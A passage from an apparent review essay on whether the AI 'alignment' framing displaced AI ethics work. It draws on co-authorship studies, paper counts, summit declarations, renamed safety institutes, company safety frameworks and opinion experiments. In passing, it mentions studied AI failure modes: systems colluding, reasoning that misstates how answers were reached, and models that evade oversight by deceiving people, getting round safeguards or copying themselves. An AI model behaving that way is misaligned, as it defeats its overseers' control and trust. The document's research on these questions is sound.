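The keywords also add some noise. "Testing" and "validation" were on the safety list and "transparency" was on the ethics list, so some authors may count as mixed only because of their vocabulary. But fewer than 10% of the papers were mixed, compared with half of the authors, which suggests that many people write about both safety and ethics but in separate papers.

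Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. A few very well-connected authors lie on the shortest paths between almost any two groups in such a network, so most of this concentration is not specific to safety and ethics. These top authors' share of the paths fell to zero when Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected people, but the same happened in the random networks.

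About 17% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random, so there is some extra distance between the fields. But only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers were within five links. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed camps. Ethics looks less tightly connected than safety, and more like a collection of smaller groups.

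### Different papers on the same problems

Researchers who never write together may still be working on the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for such problems in 3,550 papers. Their 1,770 ethics papers came from the two largest ethics conferences, starting in 2018. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the publication lists of 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers. The near-equal totals result from these choices and do not show which kind of research is more common. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then drew up a detailed list of risks and remedies, and one of them matched each paper to up to three categories.

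Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one group's papers. Ethics researchers wrote about appeals against automated decisions, software that manages workers, and AI's effects on the climate. Safety researchers wrote about outsiders who tamper with a system's reward signal, systems that collude with one another, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system would affect, while safety researchers almost never did.

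But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that concerned both fields, including models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, secrecy about training data and deliberate misuse. Both fields also study how to learn what people value and build it into a system, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider perhaps the most striking overlap. This work is close to the central task of alignment, and ethics researchers have been doing it under other names.

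Ethics and safety researchers often want the same tool for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations of a model's decisions so that someone can answer for its failures, while safety researchers want them in order to prevent those failures. A single method could serve both, so researchers working on the same problem may still frame it differently.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to compare the meaning of the titles and abstracts year by year. The two fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble the average ethics paper. If ethics researchers were adopting alignment's way of thinking, we would expect ethics papers to become more like safety papers instead. The result is only suggestive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone's abstracts sound the same, and researchers in both fields now write about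 the same chatbots.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample probably overstates the divide between ethics and safety researchers, because it leaves out all the ethics papers at the machine-learning and language conferences. Silva and Oduro found that about two-thirds of ethics papers appear there. At two of the biggest machine-learning conferences, nearly half of the ethics papers are about privacy, which is often highly technical work. The ethics researchers who publish there may have more in common with safety researchers than those at the specialist venues do. Only one person coded the papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample, so we can't tell how often someone else would have made the same choices.

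### What companies publish

Companies are a good place to check whether alignment crowded out other research. A company's research department has a limited number of staff, so a team that takes up alignment is more likely to drop something else than a growing conference, which can accept more papers on every topic.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six leading American universities. The study selected 1,178 papers on safety or reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. A language model assigned each selected paper to one of eight categories. The study divided credit for joint work, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half a paper.

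They found that company research had become concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Attention to bias had declined, and they write that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers". "Only" is probably too strong, because their charts omit any category in which an institution has fewer than ten papers. A company with nine papers on bias would look as though it had none. But the general pattern agrees with earlier studies they cite.

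Strauss and colleagues also searched for words related to risky uses and known problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These words appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, but the gap varied by topic. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8. On hallucinations and other errors, companies published 24 papers and universities 28, although companies published less than half as much overall. A company loses customers when its product gives them wrong answers, and it has less to lose when someone uses the product to mislead others.

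Only six company papers dealt with sycophancy, persuasion and related behaviour, and none covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. The data end in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released a version of GPT‑4o that flattered users.

This is the best evidence for crowding out in any of the paper counts, but it doesn't show that alignment was responsible. Companies began selling chatbots in the same years, which gave them legal and commercial reasons not to publish research on their products' biases. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the influence of people worried about existential risk, who tend to look for danger in the model itself rather than in how people use it. Their counts can't separate the two. A better test would compare companies that have a strong alignment culture with companies that sell similar products but lack one.

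Some of the missing research may also have been relabeled. Strauss and colleagues defined alignment broadly enough to include making a model helpful and harmless, and they assigned each paper to only one category. A project to stop a model from insulting minorities could reasonably have gone under either alignment or bias. Because they noticed that several papers on sycophancy had ended up under alignment, they also counted those papers separately. If company researchers now describe work on bias as alignment, they have adopted the framing, and whether anything has been lost depends on whether they still study the same harms.

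Published papers are also an incomplete record of what companies know. Strauss and colleagues cite a report that Google DeepMind had begun holding back research for competitive reasons. A company could test its models thoroughly for bias and publish nothing, which would still deprive everyone else of the results.

Counting papers understates companies' influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. These totals also understate how much other researchers draw on companies' alignment work, because the database was missing the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations.

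Influence does not seem to come from writing papers together. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities. Social science doctoral students who mapped co-authorship across 200 prominent safety papers found that the three best-known AI laboratories had produced the most papers but kept largely to themselves, while elite universities were at the centre of the network. People with more than one affiliation, often because they had moved between a university and a company in mid-career, did much to hold the network together. They were fewer than 10% of the authors but more than 60% of the best-connected quarter. The students chose the papers by hand, partly from the field's own reading lists, and a reader pointed out that fellowship programmes had contributed to hundreds of others, so the map may change. If it holds up, job changes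 are a likely way for a framing to spread between universities and companies.

### What researchers mean by it

A count of safety papers shows that the subject has grown, but not whether researchers have come to pose their problems in terms of alignment. Dönmez and Falenska (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*. They searched 37,260 abstracts from the main archive of language-processing research, dating from 2022 to August 2025. After automatic filtering, three annotators identified 497 papers about alignment. Dönmez and Falenska kept the 281 that dealt with text and with what makes a model's behaviour socially desirable.

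The 497 papers are 1.3% of the abstracts. The search will have missed some, but alignment is clearly not the usual way to pose a problem in language research. Silva and Oduro's figures support this, since safety as a whole, including alignment, was only 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025. Alignment has become a large and fast-growing specialism, and in companies it is one of the main headings for research on what could go wrong with a model. This is strong evidence that people who work on the risks of AI have adopted the framing, but it would be an exaggeration to say that alignment dominates AI research.

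The annotators also recorded what kind of behaviour each paper aimed to produce. They most often chose "underspecified", because the abstract didn't make the aim clear. Safety came second, well ahead of the other named aims, which included fitting a model to different cultures, reducing bias, and getting the humour or length of its answers right. Several of these aims already had adequate names. A paper on bias still draws attention to bias when it is presented as alignment research, but the label may encourage readers to look for the remedy in training.

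The vagueness also bears on moral standing, since many of these abstracts mention alignment without specifying with whom or what, although researchers can be vague about a goal without revering it. Because abstracts are short and the full paper may explain what they leave out, Dönmez and Falenska read some of the papers more closely. They found that authors often failed to specify which population they had in mind and rarely gave a theoretical reason for their choices. This agrees with what Smart and colleagues found in their 94 papers, and Dönmez and Falenska's search has the advantage of not having started from research on human feedback.

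### Why the counts can't show closure

Conference proceedings contain only the papers that reviewers accepted. If the proceedings include few arguments against building very capable systems, reviewers may have rejected such arguments, or critics may have sent them elsewhere or never written them. Only rejection by reviewers would be closure in the ordinary sense, but readers can't tell from the proceedings alone which of these happened.

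Published criticism doesn't settle the matter either. Silva and Oduro found one paper that described harm to Black communities in terms of safety. In it, Becerra Sandoval and Jing used the history of road safety to argue that communities should help decide what AI safety means. The paper appeared at an ethics conference, and we can't learn from a paper count whether any safety researcher read it or changed their mind. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalised coexistence", in which two groups attend the same conference but talk past each other. A table of papers by venue would look the same if the two groups were engaging with each other's work.

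Peer reviews would be better evidence. ICLR, one of the machine-learning conferences in these studies, publishes reviewers' comments on both rejected and accepted papers. Someone could collect the submissions that question whether alignment is the right goal and check whether reviewers answered the argument or dismissed it as off topic. Because ICLR rejects most submissions, they would need to compare these reviews with those of equally unconventional papers on other subjects.

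## Government texts and news coverage: which risks are named

Alignment became a large specialism at machine-learning conferences and in company laboratories, but diplomats hardly used the word. In the texts that governments agreed at four AI summits between 2023 and 2026, it appears only twice as a name for a problem with AI, once as "misalignment". This limits how widely the framing can be said to have spread. It also bears on the claim that alignment crowded out other concerns, because critics often say that talk of existential risk captured politics as well as research.

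### Four summits

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration says that the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls the "frontier" of AI, might cause serious harm through misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

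Earlier in the declaration, the same governments addressed more ordinary harms. They wrote that fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and human rights needed attention, and called all these issues "critically important". But their agenda, which included shared evidence on risks and tools for testing models, was for frontier AI. The declaration looks balanced if judged by the harms it names, even though most of its promises concern frontier models.

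Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, objected to that emphasis at the time. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) quotes her asking, of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit faked photographs, "is that not existential for her?" Harris was so senior that it would be hard to claim her objection went unheard, but the agenda did not change.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
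| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Backers** | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| **"Alignment" of AI systems** | Once | Once, as "misalignment" | No | No |
| **"Bias", "fairness" or "discrimination"** | Bias and fairness | No | No | No |
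| **Main harms and worries** | Misuse, loss of control, cyber attacks, biotechnology, disinformation, threats to privacy and rights | Chemical and biological weapons, systems that evade oversight, environmental costs | Threats to information integrity, inequality between countries, market concentration, energy use, effects on jobs | Demand for energy and resources, unspecified "security aspects" |
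| **Prominent words** | Safety, frontier | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Inclusive, sustainable, trustworthy | Access, trust, security, impact |

Governments came closest to the alignment framing in Seoul. In one of the three summit texts reproduced in the Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers warned that models might help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also warned, in language much like that of alignment researchers, that models might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying themselves without permission.

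The ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement, which Britain and the United States did not sign, doesn't mention thresholds, weapons or loss of control (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories praised the earlier summits for their work on safety, but their own priorities were mostly economic and social, and they proposed to "align" only governance efforts.

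Both countries did endorse the next text. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) contains none of the words "safety", "risk" and "harm", but uses "voluntary" ten times. The draft that the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) put before delegations nine days earlier was nearly identical, so negotiators didn't cut the missing words at the last minute. A non-binding text is easy to endorse, so the absence of these words is poor evidence that 87 countries had stopped worrying about risk.

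The row on bias is more informative. If talk of catastrophe had displaced talk of discrimination in diplomacy, we would expect "bias" to disappear as talk of catastrophe grew stronger, and in Seoul "bias" did disappear. But we might also expect "bias" to return once "misalignment" had gone, and it didn't. By New Delhi, talk of growth, access and development had replaced both. Each host also had its own priorities, and four summits are too few to separate the hosts' influence from a general trend.

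### The renamed institutes

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle added that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

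If Hogarth was right, the new name did little to reduce research on bias, because the institute had never paid it much attention. Its officials were still saying publicly that bias was outside its remit. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. He gave no funding figures, so the letter doesn't show whether the work was divided fairly.

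Kyle described the danger differently to different audiences. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the speech announcing the change, he said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Ten days later, in his letter to the committee chair, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. Alignment researchers worry about the same danger, though Kyle did not use their term for it.

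The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He said the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems and resist foreign rules it considered burdensome to American companies.

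The word "demonstrable" excludes much alignment research, because nobody can demonstrate a takeover by machines that don't exist yet. Discrimination should qualify, since researchers have demonstrated it many times, but it isn't among the centre's tasks. Lutnick also attributed the problem to a different cause. Deceptive behaviour by a model is an alignment failure if its developers didn't intend it, but a national security threat if a rival country did.

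Carvao (2025) argued in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation and speed. That is a fair reading of Lutnick's stated aims. The centre's tasks changed less than its aims, since the weapons and cyber attacks it was told to address were already standard worries in AI safety.

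In December 2025 the institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced this as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". By the following afternoon the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American centre's parent agency, had reworded its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), which now describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts". The centre itself was soon renamed, for the second time in about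 a year and a half.

The US centre may have more serious problems than its name. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish carried by América TeVé, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted a few days and the next a few months. The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems work, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

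A framing can therefore dominate a research field while governments use other words and drop them quickly. Researchers who gave up the word "alignment" would lose touch with the forums, grant programmes and reading lists organised around it, whereas a minister who gives up "safety" only has to rename an office, and may benefit from showing that the government has changed. Official vocabulary is likely to follow elections and summit hosts more closely than it follows research.

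### What word counts miss

Governments at the New Delhi summit endorsed a declaration that did not contain the word "alignment", but Britain also announced more money for alignment research there. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, new contributions, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, brought the Alignment Project's funding to more than £27 million. The institute started the project five months after it dropped "safety" from its name, and has now made its first 60 grants. Someone who followed only the institute's name and the summit declarations would wrongly conclude that alignment was losing ground in Britain during the period when the government began to fund it.

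The government defined alignment as "making sure AI acts as intended", which is task reliability in Jha and colleagues' classification. The AI Security Institute described research on AI that "follows human intent", avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control, which adds takeover avoidance. Neither said whose intentions it meant. This is modest evidence for the claim about moral standing, though a press release is short and grant-holders may be more careful.

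The British case also supports a limited version of the crowding-out argument. One public body announced that it would not focus on bias, and a few months later set up a large fund for alignment. But Kyle had moved the work on bias elsewhere in his department, and much of the fund's money came from companies and foundations that might not have funded anything else.

Word counts can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating concern about powerful machines. In the title of MIRI's 2014 agenda, "superintelligence" was the thing that people had to align. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) credits Trump with coining the term, and his officials use it as praise for American technology.

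### Which harms trigger duties

Rules are better evidence than vocabulary, because they require someone to act when they apply. Under the safety frameworks published by the leading AI companies, a company tests its model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a set threshold, the company has committed to add safeguards or withhold the model.

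Silva and Oduro, drawing largely on other people's reviews, report that these frameworks converge on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a model could disadvantage Black users in housing or employment without triggering any of the company's safeguards. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which an independent ethics committee must review, and Cohere's covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

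The two exceptions weaken the excuse that discrimination doesn't suit this kind of rule. A company could, for example, require a review whenever a model that screens job applicants rejects qualified Black applicants at least 5 percentage points more often than qualified white ones. The COMPAS dispute showed that the company would have to choose which kind of error to compare, but defining loss of control also requires contestable choices.

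A better defence for companies is that discrimination in hiring or lending is already illegal, while few laws dealt with machines escaping control when the frameworks began. It makes sense to write voluntary rules to fill that gap. But discrimination law mostly applies to the employer or lender who made the decision. The company that built the model is further removed from that decision, and its framework gives it no reason to look for discrimination.

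Some legislators have made the same distinction. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. In the Blueprint, making AI safe included audits and protection against discrimination, while the bill dealt with incidents that cause mass casualties or very large financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Neither text was binding, since the Blueprint was only advice and California's governor vetoed the bill.

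California passed a successor, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve certain weapons, a cyber attack or other serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. This definition would exclude a hiring model that wrongly rejected a million people.

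The European Union's AI Act starts from what people use a system for, and classes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and public bodies must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using most of these systems. The Act also regulates general-purpose models, so one law can address both discrimination and frontier risks.

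The order in which the duties take effect is less reassuring. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal contained the rules for high-risk systems, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The general-purpose rules have applied since August 2025, but the high-risk rules don't apply yet. Lobbying by companies that would have to follow the rules and slow progress on technical standards are both plausible reasons for the delay, and neither has much to do with alignment.

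American companies have meanwhile promised to monitor their models' capabilities. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December, describes the accord that their leaders signed with Trump in September. The companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have complied. Trump calls the accord morally binding. Its promises fit the safety framing, although he does not share that framing's main fear, that AI could escape human control.

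### Did existential risk displace other news?

In the spring of 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. By summer many critics were saying that the publicity distracted people from present harms, though hardly anyone on either side offered measurements. *Nature* wrote in June that talk of AI destroying humanity suited technology companies and got in the way of regulation.

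The best-known attempt to supply some came at the end of that year, from someone who worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the safety camp than to its critics. The main test compared Google searches for existential risk since January 2022 with searches for 14 other topics, including algorithmic bias, copyright and several ethics researchers and organisations. A statistical model estimated how much searches for each topic rose or fell as searches for existential risk increased, after allowing for general interest in AI.

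The estimate was indistinguishable from zero for ten of the 14 topics. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose with interest in existential risk. Searches for "copyright" fell by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in that interest, roughly a drop from the 50th percentile to the 38th. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. The test's conclusions mention copyright as a possible exception but omit AI ethics, although that result is harder to reconcile with the claim that there was no distraction.

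Both declines are small, and actual searches for both topics were higher after the publicity than before it. The estimates also depend on the assumption that nothing except general interest in AI affected both sets of searches. News often violates that assumption; for example, a lawsuit against an AI company could raise searches for copyright in a week when nobody was writing about extinction.

Funding and policy decisions are evidence against the strong claim that concern about catastrophic risk draws money and attention away from present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, so attention to catastrophic risk may even have helped to raise that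 money. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its protections against both kinds of harm.

None of this measures news coverage directly. Searches show what people were curious about, but a film or a friend may have prompted that curiosity. Anthis and colleagues analysed newspaper articles, which are a much better sample of the press, but did not record which harms each one named. To find out whether coverage of extinction displaced coverage of discrimination, researchers would have to code articles by the harms they describe, from well before the spring of 2023 until well after it, and adjust for the overall growth in AI coverage, as with counts of papers. Experiments would be needed to test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about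 discrimination.

News reports can also make a framing seem more prominent than it is in the documents. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) grouped Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that significantly emphasized frontier risks, and presented New Delhi as the one that widened the subject. The Paris signatories had already done most of the widening. A reader who relied on such reports would think governments focused on safety for a year longer than they did.

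Journalists sometimes reject officials' terms, however. Engadget reports that most publications have refused to write "super intelligence", even after Trump grew angry with the *Wall Street Journal* for not adopting it. That term was easy to refuse because readers already had a good one and the new one's origin was well known. Reporters are probably less likely to question a word like "safety", which sounds like a plain description and isn't obviously tied to any person or group.

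## Experiments and surveys: does one framing crowd out others?

Researchers can test the effect of warnings about extinction by showing them to some people and not to others, though they can't observe how the past few years would have gone without such warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments of this kind with 10,800 participants. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced each sample by gender and political ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

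Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in topic.

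Participants then rated various risks. In February they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they used all three questions.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | February | May | June |
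| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28* (1–5 scale) | | +0.25* (1–5 scale); +0.31 (1–10 scale) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18* (1–5 scale) | | +0.12 (1–5 scale); +0.14 (1–10 scale) |
| Likelihood of present harms | | +0.36 (1–10 scale) | +0.07 (1–10 scale) |
| Impact of present harms | | −0.42 (1–10 scale) | +0.11 (1–10 scale) |

The asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, chance alone would make three or four of them look true at the usual 5% threshold.

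Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it. It didn't reliably make them less worried about present harms, and in February it made them slightly more worried. The May result on impact is an exception that a supporter of the distraction hypothesis could fairly cite, although it just missed the corrected threshold (0.051 instead of 0.05). The larger June experiment did not repeat it, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that June's result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. The May and June results average to a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so if there is any distraction of this kind, it is small.

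In June, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the two kinds of harm as about equal in impact.

### What the headlines leave untested

These results are good evidence against one form of crowding out, in which a person who reads about extinction stops caring about discrimination. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, praised the study and said publicly that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it appeared. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion from distraction among the groups that lobby governments. The experiments did not test the second kind, but he thought events had not borne it out either. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More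 Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made a more careful claim than the one in her article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

The main limitation is that ratings don't require trade-offs. Someone can rate both extinction and biased hiring software 8 out of 10, but a foundation with $10 million can't give $10 million to each. Journal space and officials' time are limited in the same way. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which comes closer to a real choice, but their article tests the distraction hypothesis with the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, interprets the result similarly. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals,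 but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much weaker exposure than following the news for several years. People in the control group had presumably seen plenty of stories about AI and extinction before February 2024, so the experiments measure only the effect of a few more headlines. Longer exposure can change views about extinction much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from advanced AI, if people develop it unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. These people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and most of the public would not start at 50%. But the event shows that opinion on extinction can change substantially in a couple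 of hours, and nobody has shown that this much persuasion would leave concern about present harms unchanged.

A critic would need more than a correlation to show that talk of existential risk distracts institutions from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the argument into three steps: investment and hype increased, talk of existential risk caused the increase, and the increase drew effort away from present harms. The second step is the weakest, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk.

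### Testing the word itself

The Zurich experiments test an extinction framing, which is related to the alignment framing but not the same. People can read a headline about machines ending humanity without being told that the cause is a badly specified goal or that the remedy is better training. They could conclude instead that governments should ban the machines.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a small experiment that comes closer to testing this. Field randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. The first was an excerpt from "Of myths and moonshine", the 2014 essay in which Russell set out the value alignment problem. The others were Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies in general, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article on AI misuse that didn't mention human-level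 AI or extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

The experts liked Russell's excerpt best, but no reading changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. The sample was too small to support Field's suggestion that experts have settled worldviews that resist new arguments. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was close to a full point on the five-point scale. The headlines in the Zurich experiments shifted people's responses by about a quarter of a point, with hundreds of people in each group.

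A better test of the alignment framing would describe one incident in several ways. Participants could read about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a failure of alignment, computer security or corporate responsibility, and then say whom they blamed and what should happen next. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes suitable questions. Before and after the experiment, participants say who is responsible for harms such as a misinformation campaign or a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and whether people may become unable to control future systems. Answers to such questions would show a change in how people diagnose a problem, which a framing is supposed to affect and a rating of concern can miss.

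### Messages that mobilise

Some campaigners against AI risk have concluded that talking about extinction is a poor way to win public support. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

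The paper's explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect extinction to their own lives. The paper also identifies two segments of the public, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", as the most likely to take civic action after hearing about nearer harms.

This research was done for a campaign whose sponsors want the public to demand regulation, and they were looking for the message that would produce the most demand. They have a reason to measure mobilisation honestly, since they would waste money on a message that failed. But they have less reason to ask whether people who mobilise over children's use of chatbots will end up supporting the rules that would prevent a catastrophe, even though parents might be satisfied with an age limit.

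If campaigners follow this advice, present harms would displace extinction in their publicity, the opposite of what critics of the safety community fear. It would also be harder to measure crowding out from organisations' public statements, because a group could talk about jobs while working for limits on very capable models.

Public opinion may have shifted since these tests. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents to a September poll saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll followed a series of warnings from people in the industry. A single poll with different wording can't show a trend, but it is a reason not to assume extinction would still come last.

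### What worries AI researchers

If alignment were the default way to think about AI's dangers, we might expect AI researchers to bring it up without prompting. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that gave them the chance to do so. The team, from University College London, emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had written papers on AI and related subjects posted on a large preprint site. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, and about 5.3% finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 people, 77% of them in universities or research organisations.

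One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

| Worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
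| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the last figure, which they see as a corrective to AI safety's concern with speculative dangers. The figure depends partly on how finely they divided the answers. Their separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety add up to 12.0%, or less if some answers appear in two of them. Together they would rank above malicious use. But bias, privacy and inequality add up to 12.3% when counted the same way, so neither the safety community's subjects nor the ethics community's are close to being what most researchers worry about. Nearly a quarter of the answers were about people using AI maliciously, carelessly or with too much trust.

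The answers depended heavily on the format of the question. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% of respondents ticked misinformation when the same survey gave them a list of possible harms. Fewer than 9% named it when they had to write down a single worry. A harm can therefore score low on the open question because few researchers consider it their greatest worry, even if many are concerned about it.

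*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first report on the survey, published by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, also found that researchers want AI to reflect human values, which is close to the broadest meaning of alignment. Many researchers may approve of this aim without seeing failure to achieve it as the main danger. In that case, more researchers would approve of alignment than adopt it as their framing.

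### The probability of extinction

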